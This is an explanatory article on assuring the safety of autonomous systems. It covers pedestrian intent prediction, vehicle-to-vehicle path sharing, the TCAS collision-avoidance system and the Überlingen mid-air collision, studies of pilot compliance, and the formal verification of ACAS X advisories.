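# Safety assurance for autonomous systems: interaction with people and interaction between machines

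## What safety assurance is, and why it matters who is on the other side

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, mining trucks, warehouse robots and share-trading programs. Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long done this work for aircraft, railways and factory machinery, and a few of those systems have run without a driver for decades. London's Docklands Light Railway is one, and its good safety record owes much to its surroundings. As McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), physical controls keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains' movement.

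A driverless car in a city gets neither kind of help. Its safety depends partly on what it meets and on what that person or machine does next.

### One car, two encounters

A driverless car on a city street brakes for a person at the kerb ahead, who may or may not step out. The person's position is not enough to establish whether they will cross, because the intention to cross is an internal decision and cameras record only its outward signs. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) distinguishes this intention from a forecast of where the pedestrian will be.

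Early on, those signs are weak. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) used dashcam recordings from Toronto to compare people who went on to cross with people who did not. Four seconds before the event, 38% of the crossers were moving towards the road, but so were 30% of the others. Head direction separated the groups better: 73% of the crossers had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of the others. Four seconds matters because, by the paper's calculation, a surprised driver with the brakes that regulations require needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. The best prediction program for the Toronto recordings scored 0.84 at four seconds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means rating every crosser as more likely to cross than every non-crosser. On recordings from other places, which were not used to train it, the same program scored 0.56. Only 59 of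 those clips were usable at four seconds, so the exact figure is unreliable, but no program tested on them scored above 0.63.

Now the same car meets a driverless van that is about to pull into its lane and has broadcast its path. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) describes a scheme in which each vehicle periodically transmits the path it plans to follow over the next few seconds, and the two vehicles exchange messages every 100 milliseconds during a joint manoeuvre. The car can brake by as much as the van's path requires, without having to guess at a state of mind.

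*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulated highway lane changes with and without vehicles sharing their planned paths. When vehicles predicted each other's movements by assuming constant speed, 57% of coordinated lane changes succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in denser traffic. When they shared their paths, 85% and 79% succeeded. A lane change counted as successful if it was completed as planned, so these figures don't measure crash avoidance. The simulation also gave each vehicle nearly perfect knowledge of its neighbours' plans, and results with real radio links and software would presumably be somewhat worse.

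The encounter with the pedestrian is a *human-machine interaction*, meaning that a person's behaviour, as operator, co-worker or bystander, affects whether the outcome is safe. The encounter with the van is a *machine-machine interaction*, meaning that automated systems respond to each other with no person acting in the time available. A supervisor in the van who needs several seconds to take the wheel doesn't change this, because the exchange is over in half a second. If a person were driving the van, the car would again have to guess what a human would do.

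### How engineers build confidence

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, describes assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it in a logical argument. Assurance does not guarantee that a system is safe. The evidence should include attempts to make the system misbehave, and a team that has found no unfavourable evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

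Much of the evidence comes from *verification*, checking that a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the car to start braking within 0.1 seconds of detecting a person in its lane. Engineers can verify that on a track with a dummy and a clock. *Validation* is checking that the specification is right for the real use. The same car could fail validation because, on a street lined with parked cars, a child may step into the lane too close for any brakes to help. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Researchers have applied it to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

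Evidence from one setting may be worth little in another. A system's *operating conditions*, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the places, speeds, weather and traffic covered by its approval, such as dry city streets below 50 km/h. A *fallback* is what the system does when it can no longer continue safely. For example, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection drone for underground mines that retraces its path and lands when it loses its signal. The report, which came out of a workshop of about thirty specialists, calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue.

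A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. For a driverless taxi, engineers might break the claim "acceptably safe in this district by day" into smaller claims about detecting pedestrians, braking, and stopping after a sensor fault, and support each with test results. *Certification* is a decision by a regulator or accredited body that a system meets the requirements for use, as when a transport authority approves a new car model. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require the vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules centre on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous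 vehicles* (2026).

The cases of the pedestrian and the van differ mostly in the *response model*, which is the assurer's assumption about how the other party will react, how fast and how reliably. Farrell and colleagues note that many specifications combine an assumption about the surroundings with a guarantee of what the system will do if that assumption holds. The response model is part of the assumption. If it is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies, however good the proof or testing behind it.

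For road traffic, the standard IEEE 2846-2022 has designers express the response model as limits on what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, such as a maximum speed or braking rate. The standard sets only a minimum list of assumptions and leaves the refinement to regulators or manufacturers, as *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) observes. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) analyzed almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen and took the largest value they saw as the limit. For a vehicle driving ahead, the hardest braking in 328 cases was about 2 m/s². An ordinary car can brake about three times as hard in an emergency. The measured limit therefore describes ordinary driving on that campus quite well, but a designer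 who used it to set following distances would leave too little room for the car ahead to make an emergency stop.

### Speed, predictability and situational awareness

How good a response model can be depends largely on three properties of the encounter.

Speed is mostly arithmetic. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$, with reaction time $\tau$ and braking rate $b$, needs a distance

$$h = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

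to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, which is an assumed figure but an ordinary one, covers 45 metres before the brakes come on. A machine that reacts in 0.1 seconds covers 3 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres in either case, so the totals are 120 metres and 78 metres. The machine's 0.1 seconds is plausible: the collision-avoidance system in *REACT* (2025) had an average response latency of 35 to 50 milliseconds, which leaves some time for the brakes themselves to act.

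Pedestrians also take time to react. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) built a simulated pedestrian that updates its choice of movement every 0.3 seconds and then takes another 0.35 seconds, on average, to change its movement. They based both values on earlier measurements of human movement.

People and machines each have to predict what the other will do, and designers have some control over how predictable the machine is. Wang and colleagues collect findings that pedestrians take a low approach speed as a sign that a car will give way, and that they start crossing earlier when the car stops farther from the crossing. A car that slows early and stops well short of the crossing is therefore fairly easy for a pedestrian to interpret.

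Safety also depends on how well the machine's software can predict what people will do, and considerate braking does not solve that. Pedestrians hesitate at the kerb, accept smaller gaps the longer they have waited, and start to cross and then turn back. When a car gets too close, they may run forward or step backwards. Their habits also depend on the traffic. In the simulations, pedestrians among more yielding drivers crossed more directly and took less evasive action. If real people adapt in the same way to cautious driverless cars, footage from before the cars arrived will be a poor guide to how people behave around them.

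*Situational awareness* has a standard definition from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who set it out in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises its three levels:

1. perceiving what is nearby;
2. understanding what it means;
3. anticipating what happens next.

A machine can manage level 1 and still fail at the other two. Its sensors may register an object's distance and speed while its software cannot usefully interpret what the object is doing there. McDermid and colleagues think the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems is that the machine makes decisions without the understanding of context that people acquire as they grow up. Vinkestijn and You cite a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before it. Reacting quickly does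 little to make up for a delay of more than four seconds in recognising the danger.

The van's broadcast avoids part of this difficulty by giving the car a level 3 forecast, so the car's software need not work out why the van is turning. But a message contains only what its sender put into it. In the simulated lane changes, most of the failures that remained with shared paths began more than 500 metres ahead, outside the range of the forecasts, where a vehicle braked or changed lanes and the effects spread back through the traffic.

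### Two opposing expectations

One way to sort autonomous systems is by whether there is one agent or several, and whether people take part. That gives four groups:

- a single agent, such as a driverless car or a drone;
- a group of agents, such as a robot swarm;
- an agent that assists a person, such as a care robot or a diagnostic program;
- a group of agents that work with people, such as robots alongside rescue crews after a disaster.

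A driverless car counts as a single agent in this scheme, but within a minute it may deal with a pedestrian, a human driver and another driverless vehicle. Each encounter needs its own response model, so the encounter is a better unit for assurance than the system.

We might expect interaction between machines to be easier to assure than interaction with people, because engineers can specify how both machines behave but not how a pedestrian does. Aviation shows this approach at its best. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) notes that every participant in aviation has to follow a common protocol for resolving conflicts, and that safety holds as long as they all do.

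The opposite expectation is that coupled machines will fail together, faster than anyone can step in. Two vehicles on a 100-millisecond cycle can exchange fifteen rounds of messages in the 1.5 seconds a human driver needs to react. Machines that share software also share its faults, whereas one driver's distraction does not make the next driver distracted. Li and colleagues point out that a single update can change two million vehicles overnight.

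They also show that specifying each machine separately may not be enough, even when nothing is broken. Suppose a regulator tests every new car against the same reference car, once behind it and once in front. To illustrate their argument with numbers, let all the cars travel at 30 m/s, 15 metres apart, with reaction times of 0.1 seconds. The car in front makes an emergency stop, and the one behind has the leader's braking distance plus the gap in which to stop.

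| Car behind | Car in front | Distance needed | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A (brakes at 5.5 m/s²) | Reference car (6 m/s²) | 85 m | 90 m | safe |
| Reference car (6 m/s²) | Car B (7 m/s²) | 78 m | 79 m | safe |
| Car A (5.5 m/s²) | Car B (7 m/s²) | 85 m | 79 m | collision |

The two remaining pairings with the reference car are also safe, so both new cars pass. But they collide the first time A follows B on the road. Li and colleagues derive a stricter test that would prevent this. Broadly, a car passes only if it brakes no harder than the reference car and stops in no greater distance, and A and B would both fail. However, the test also rejects cars that might never have met another car they were unsafe with.

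Braking is a simple case that involves only two numbers per car. In a simulated warehouse, Li and colleagues tried 256 robot designs that differed only in which neighbouring squares a robot gives way to. Only 38 of the designs could work alongside copies of themselves, and no more than five different designs could share the floor at once without collisions or lasting deadlock.

People are much worse than robots at keeping to a specification, but they improvise. A pedestrian who has misjudged a gap jumps back, and this often prevents the accident. Car A won't do anything similar unless its developers thought of it beforehand. Which expectation is closer to the truth may well differ between cockpits, factory floors, roads, mines, financial markets and software, because these settings differ in whether anyone has the authority to specify both sides and in how long a person has to step in.

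## Pilots who receive collision-avoidance commands

Aviation is unusual in that regulators can specify both sides of an encounter and a person has about half a minute to act. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last defence against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry it. TCAS works out whether an aircraft should climb or descend, but on most aircraft the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. An encounter between two airliners can therefore involve both interaction between machines and interaction with people. The two TCAS units automatically coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends, and each crew then has to carry out the command it receives.

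### How TCAS works

Every airliner has a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US aviation regulator's account of a 2002 collision, TCAS interrogates aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below. It reads each aircraft's altitude from the reply and works out its distance, bearing and closing speed. It then calculates the time left until that aircraft and its own are closest to each other.

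That time triggers the alarms. Above 20,000 feet, a *traffic advisory* comes when 48 seconds remain. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are then still 12 nautical miles apart. The crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the traffic display is too imprecise and the other crew would not know what to expect.

A *resolution advisory* follows at 35 seconds if the aircraft are still on course to pass too close. It is always a vertical command, such as "Climb, climb". An instrument marks in green the vertical speeds the pilot should fly and in red the ones to avoid. The crew should act at once, without asking air traffic control.

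The two TCAS units must not both select a climb. When one unit selects a direction, it immediately transmits the selection to the other aircraft over the radio link that carries the interrogations, and the other unit may then select only the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address switches. TCAS rechecks the encounter every second and can strengthen a command from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it, or reverse it.

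### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at a right angle. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, which was normal practice at night, and the controller had to move between two screens ten feet apart because of a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and the visual collision warning on his display. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried three times to call him.

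The FAA gives this timeline for the last 50 seconds:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeys. The Tupolev's crew follows the controller. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend. |
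| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:13 | The controller warns the Tupolev's crew of traffic on their right. The Boeing is on their left. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports the TCAS descent by radio. The controller is busy at the other screen. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had twice pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The first time, the answer was that the controller was guiding them down.

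Both TCAS units issued correct, opposite commands, and testing either one against its specification would have revealed no fault. The failure was in the designers' assumption that a crew would follow a TCAS command even against a controller's instruction. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The TCAS manufacturer's guide was ambiguous, describing the system as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on clearer guidance from the FAA. The investigators concluded that both crews did what their airlines had trained them to do.

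The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS command. It also found underlying causes. The international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated a single controller on duty at night. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) argues that the bureau paid too little attention to how the company prepared for the maintenance work. It also points to two earlier near misses with similarities to the accident, from which the Swiss organisations could have learned.

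Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees. ICAO and national authorities did give TCAS commands precedence, as Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) recounts. The BFU reasoned that a resolution advisory appears only when the controller's separation has already failed or is failing, and that a crew has no time to discuss it. A TCAS command also takes account of what the other aircraft's unit has chosen, whereas the Zurich controller did not know that either unit had issued a command.

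Controllers still depend largely on the crew to tell them about a resolution advisory. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international associations of controllers and pilots, asks controllers to stop giving instructions once a pilot has announced one. At Überlingen, a crew announced its advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, and the controller did not hear. The BFU therefore also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

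### The pilot that TCAS assumes

TCAS times its commands on the assumption that pilots respond as ICAO's *standard pilot model* specifies. In this model, the pilot starts the manoeuvre 5 seconds after the command and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the commanded vertical rate.

Take an aircraft in level flight that receives a command to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second, with $T = 35$ seconds to go. With delay $\tau$, acceleration $a$ and climb rate $v$, the height gained is

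$$h = v\left(T - \tau - \frac{v}{2a}\right)$$

An acceleration of 0.25 g is about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach its climb rate and gains 39 feet in that time. It then climbs for another 26.9 seconds and gains 672 feet, for a total of about 710 feet. If the other aircraft descends in the same way, they pass about 1,400 feet further apart than they otherwise would.

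Each further second of delay reduces the vertical separation by 25 feet. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen took about 12 seconds to reach the commanded rate, roughly four more than in the model, and so lost at most 100 feet. A slow response in the right direction is therefore a fairly small problem. The Tupolev's crew went the wrong way, which cancelled the separation that the Boeing's descent was meant to create.

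The aircraft gains less height if it is already descending when the command to climb arrives. Suppose it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It sinks 125 feet during the 5-second delay, then takes 6.2 seconds to reverse its motion. Thirty-five seconds after the command, it is only about 470 feet above where it started. Each extra second of delay now reduces that height by 50 feet, because the aircraft spends it sinking instead of climbing.

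### How pilots respond in practice

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to find out what pilots actually do, since the standard model describes only what they should do. The study, done for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, covered more than nine million flight hours. In 84% of the encounters with a resolution advisory, only one of the two aircraft received one, so the units had nothing to coordinate and the response depended on one crew.

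The study examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. It could not assess 144 of them, which only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include the limits. For the rest, the strict measure followed industry guidance and compared the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the commanded one. By that measure, crews followed 38% of the advisories and flew the opposite way in 34%.

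These figures make pilots look worse than they are. Nine in ten of the "opposite" responses were to commands to level off. TCAS often gives such a command when an aircraft climbs fast towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet above that altitude. TCAS does not take into account that the climbing aircraft is about to level off anyway. The aircraft in these cases were climbing at about 2,100 feet per minute on average. From that rate, a pilot who matches the standard model exactly does nothing for 5 seconds and then reduces the climb by about 480 feet per minute every second. After 8 seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the strict measure does not count even this pilot as following the command. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the "opposite" responses were late rather than wrong.

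They therefore devised an adjusted measure, based on whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed by as much as the standard model would allow in the same time. Under this measure, a response counts as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

| Response | Strict measure, 8 seconds | Strict measure, 12 seconds | Adjusted measure, 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
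| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% |
| No response | not separated | not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 894 |

Michalski and Drozdowski do not settle which measure is better, though they suspect that the strict one counts too many opposite responses. The strict measure also gave some pilots 11 seconds to respond rather than 8, because, as *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) explains, the radar may register an advisory up to three seconds late. Still, the adjusted measure seems the fairer test of whether a pilot tried to obey, and it shows that opposite responses are very rare. IFATCA had reported the 34% to pilots and controllers as a finding about wrong manoeuvres, which now looks like a considerable overstatement.

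The results for commands to climb or descend are harder to excuse. Crews followed no more than about a third of these, by either measure after 8 and 12 seconds and by the strict measure after 16 seconds. By the strict measure, crews above 29,000 feet responded too weakly to 20 of 28 climb commands, so the common explanation that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft and judge for themselves does not account for all the weak responses. The researchers did not investigate the crews' reasons.

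Lack of practice may partly explain how pilots respond to collision-avoidance advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

Few encounters were very close, so there is little data on whether it matters if pilots don't follow the command. Among aircraft that received a climb command and passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, the two whose crews followed it by the adjusted measure passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft. The seventeen whose crews did not respond passed at an average of 297 feet, including one at 24 feet. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are too uneven in size to show how much the response contributed.

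Some pilots would have received no command at all. Over 14 days, the radars recorded 122,068 airline flights, of which 696 spent at least five minutes at or above 10,000 feet with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. On another 1,715 flights, TCAS was off, out of service or missing. Together, these were about 2% of the flights, and another aircraft's TCAS cannot coordinate a manoeuvre with any of them.

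### When pilots ignore the command

In American data, pilots' responses depend heavily on the situation. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) analysed 80,955 encounters that radars near large US airports recorded between 2008 and 2016. Each began with a command to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot counted as responding if the aircraft reached just 400 feet per minute in the commanded direction within 15 seconds. Even by this lenient test, pilots responded in only 56% of the encounters.

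When the command opposed the aircraft's current motion, compliance fell to 29%. Much of the drop came from aircraft on approach to parallel runways, where a climb command means giving up the landing and the crew can often see the neighbouring aircraft. Pilots there obeyed 7% of the commands that opposed their motion. Away from parallel approaches they obeyed 47% of such commands, still well below the 62% for all commands outside parallel approaches. Under the standard model, delay reduces vertical separation most when the command opposes the aircraft's motion.

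Many of the ignored commands were probably safe to ignore. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis of US radar data in which 51% of advisories went to aircraft that were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. US rules also let a crew decline a command if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight or believe the manoeuvre would be dangerous. A pilot who sees the other aircraft lined up with the other runway and keeps descending may well be right. The radar data cannot distinguish that pilot from one who has mistaken a different aircraft for the threat.

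To estimate the effect on safety, Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters. They measured how far TCAS reduced the chance of a near collision, meaning that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran the simulation with four models of the pilot:

- The pilot always responds.
- The pilot responds to 86% of all commands.
- The pilot responds to 66% of climb and descend commands and to every other command.
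- The chance of responding to a climb or descend command depends on the encounter, including whether the command opposes the current motion. The pilot follows every other command.

The computed risk rose with each step down this list. A pilot who sometimes fails to respond is naturally less safe than one who always does. But the other three models all derive from the same data, and the 86% is the average of the 66% and the 100%, so overall response rates cannot explain why risk kept rising. It rose because pilots are less likely to obey in the encounters where obeying helps most, and the average overstates how often they obey in those encounters. An assurer who uses an average response rate in the response model will therefore conclude that TCAS is safer than it is.

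The size of this effect is probably uncertain, because the response rates came from mostly harmless encounters, while the simulated encounters were dangerous. Pilots may respond more readily when the threat is real. If so, the model that depends on the encounter overstates the risk. This is hard to check because dangerous encounters are rare.

The result can also inform design. If a climb and a descent would both resolve a conflict, the better command may be the one pilots are more likely to follow, even if the other would give slightly more separation if obeyed. A designer who assumes perfect obedience would miss this. The same applies to ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS.

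### Letting the autopilot respond

If pilots do not follow commands reliably, an obvious remedy is to let the autopilot fly them. Flight International reported that Airbus had built this function and that the European regulator had certified it for the A380. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed just inside the green range while the crew watches. Once the conflict is over, the autopilot flies back towards the altitude selected before the alarm. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

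According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the autopilot starts the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 g. In the 35-second example, the aircraft climbs 685 to 760 feet, compared with 710 feet for the standard pilot that TCAS assumes. The autopilot is therefore hardly faster than the standard pilot, but it responds this way every time, which real pilots often do not.

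Crews seem willing to let the autopilot follow resolution advisories. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021) reports that crews left the autopilot on during 91% of advisories in more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft. Airbus is describing its own product, however, and does not give the number of advisories behind the percentage. The function is standard on new aircraft, but adoption was slower on older types. In 2021, only slightly more than 30% of the A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had it active, though Airbus noted that some of the others needed only activation.

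European researchers also simulated what would happen if every aircraft with TCAS responded automatically. SESAR's *Altitude capture laws improving compatibility with ACAS* reports that safety improved whatever the researchers assumed about how many aircraft had TCAS and how well pilots complied, but it gives no figure for the improvement. The same project tested a function that prevents many commands. When a traffic advisory sounds near the assigned altitude, the autopilot reduces the rate of climb or descent early, so that TCAS no longer predicts a collision. In the simulations this made a resolution advisory 30 times less likely in such encounters. Pilots might also trust commands more if fewer of them were needless, though the simulations did not test that.

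Experiments with people in the cockpit gave more mixed results. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) put airline pilots in a flight simulator with a working TCAS and an air traffic controller who guided them through busy traffic into Dallas-Fort Worth. The pilots complied fully in 68% of the runs. Training helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the percentage of compliance in crossing climbs, where the aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude.

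A crossing climb is alarming to watch because the aircraft first moves towards the threat. It would be natural for a pilot to intervene, but the published summary does not say whether that caused the drop. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reports that pilots in an earlier experiment let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. When they disconnected it, the command was generally confusing and the controller was telling them something different.

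The Tupolev's crew faced this kind of disagreement. Automatic response may therefore help least when it is most needed, because a pilot who trusts the controller over TCAS can switch the automatic response off. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports a similar result from another simulator study. Automatic response improved compliance overall, but pilots disengaged it in some of the situations where pilots had earlier failed to comply by hand. IFATCA advises crews to keep the autopilot connected and monitor the manoeuvre closely.

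The function also creates some work for the crew afterwards. Pritchett notes that pilots had trouble remembering their autopilot settings from before the alarm, and that the manoeuvre effectively erased the controller's speed and altitude targets. Like a driver who takes back control from an automated car, the pilot has to work out what the machine is now doing. If the pilot fails to do so, the aircraft could return to the wrong altitude in busy airspace.

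## Proving collision-avoidance logic safe: ACAS X

The FAA wanted ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, to give better alerts and fewer needless ones. Engineers wrote the decision rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, a computer calculates a very large table of scores in advance, and the aircraft consults it in flight. Nobody can check a table of that size by reading it, so researchers have tried to prove mathematically when its advice is safe.

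The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists versions of ACAS X for aeroplanes (Xa and Xo), unmanned aircraft (Xu) and helicopters (Xr). Like TCAS, ACAS X interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. It also receives ADS-B, a signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position and velocity at least once a second. ACAS X checks these broadcasts against the transponder replies and can work from the replies alone if the broadcasts are invalid.

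### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, describe how the designers built the table. They treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action changes the odds of what happens next and those odds depend only on the current state. The state includes such things as the height difference between the aircraft and their vertical speeds. A near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) carries a large penalty. Issuing an advisory carries a small one. The score of action $a$ in state $s$ is then

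$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $R$ is the immediate penalty, written as a negative number, and $P$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The computer starts from the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. In flight, ACAS X finds the table entries closest to the current state, interpolates between them and picks the action with the highest score. A few additional rules can modify the choice.

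The model represents the pilot's response through $P$. After a command to climb, the aircraft may have begun to climb by the next state, or the pilot may not yet have reacted, and the model assigns a probability to each outcome.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why variation in pilots' reaction times matters. Two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and one receives a command to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Once its pilot starts the manoeuvre, the aircraft needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the command comes 15 seconds before the aircraft meet, a pilot who always reacts after exactly 5 seconds has time to spare. A pilot who has a one-in-six chance of starting the manoeuvre in each second also has an average delay of 5 seconds, but starts too late to gain 100 feet before the aircraft meet 16% of the time. If the command comes 25 seconds before they meet,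 that falls to 3%.

Alerting early, though, produces unnecessary advisories, because many conflicts resolve themselves. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory a penalty of 0.01, ignoring the option of waiting. If the chance of a near collision is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.10 for staying silent and 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.16, or about 0.026, for an advisory at 15 seconds, so the advisory is clearly better. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected penalty is 0.005 for staying silent and about 0.011 for the advisory, so silence is better. A table computed for the pilot who always responds on time would tend to alert too late for the other pilot.

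The averaging problem that Londner and Moss found in simulations of TCAS can also occur in ACAS X. A table built on one overall response rate will favour commands that real pilots are likely to ignore. A designer can instead let the probability of a response depend on the state.

The NTSB describes the models behind ACAS X as based on machine learning, but the table is fixed before the aircraft takes off and does not change with experience. A fixed table is considerably easier to verify.

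### Which advice is provably safe

The table divides a five-dimensional space of encounters into 29,212,664 regions. Checking them directly would involve at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021).

Jeannin and colleagues avoided this by first working out a *safe region* for each advisory without using the table. An advisory's safe region is the set of positions and speeds from which no near collision can happen as long as the pilot follows the advisory. They could then look up the table's advisory for a particular situation and check whether the situation lies in that advisory's safe region.

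Consider the command to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, with the other aircraft (the "intruder") approaching head-on in level flight. In the simplest version of the model, the pilot reacts at once. The least the pilot may do is accelerate upwards at $a$ = 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the commanded rate $v_{lo}$, then hold that rate. Starting from vertical speed $v$, the aircraft's height gain after time $t$ is

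$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while accelerating} \\[4pt] v_{lo}t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

Let the intruder start at horizontal distance $r$ and relative height $h$, closing at speed $r_v$. It is in the safe region if, at every future moment,

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \text{ ft} \quad\text{or}\quad h < h_n(t) - 100 \text{ ft}$$

For a climb command to be safe, the intruder must always be either far enough to the side or far enough below. If both aircraft are level at the same height, the command is safe when at least 5.6 seconds remain before they come within 500 feet horizontally. If the intruder is 200 feet higher, the command needs 13.6 seconds, because the aircraft has to climb through the intruder's altitude. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, these times rise to 10.6 and 18.6 seconds. So when the intruder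 is 200 feet higher and 10 seconds away, a descent is provably safe but a climb is not.

The proof has to cover more than this minimum climb, because a pilot who climbs harder is also obeying the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues wrote the encounter as a short program that repeats any number of times. On each repetition, ACAS X either keeps its advisory or switches to another whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot then chooses any vertical acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move according to the laws of motion. A system that combines discrete decisions with continuous movement is called a *hybrid system*. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that no run of the program ends in a near collision.

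Later versions of the model add the pilot's delay and encounters that are not head-on. The guarantee still depends on these assumptions:

- The pilot reacts within 5 seconds to a first advisory and within 3 seconds to a strengthened one.
- The pilot accelerates at no less than 0.25 g, or a third of g for a strengthened advisory, until the aircraft reaches the commanded rate.
- The aircraft's own vertical acceleration stays below a fixed limit, usually half of g.
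- Both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, at constant speed.
- The intruder's vertical speed does not change.
- There is only one intruder.
- The encounter begins in a safe region.

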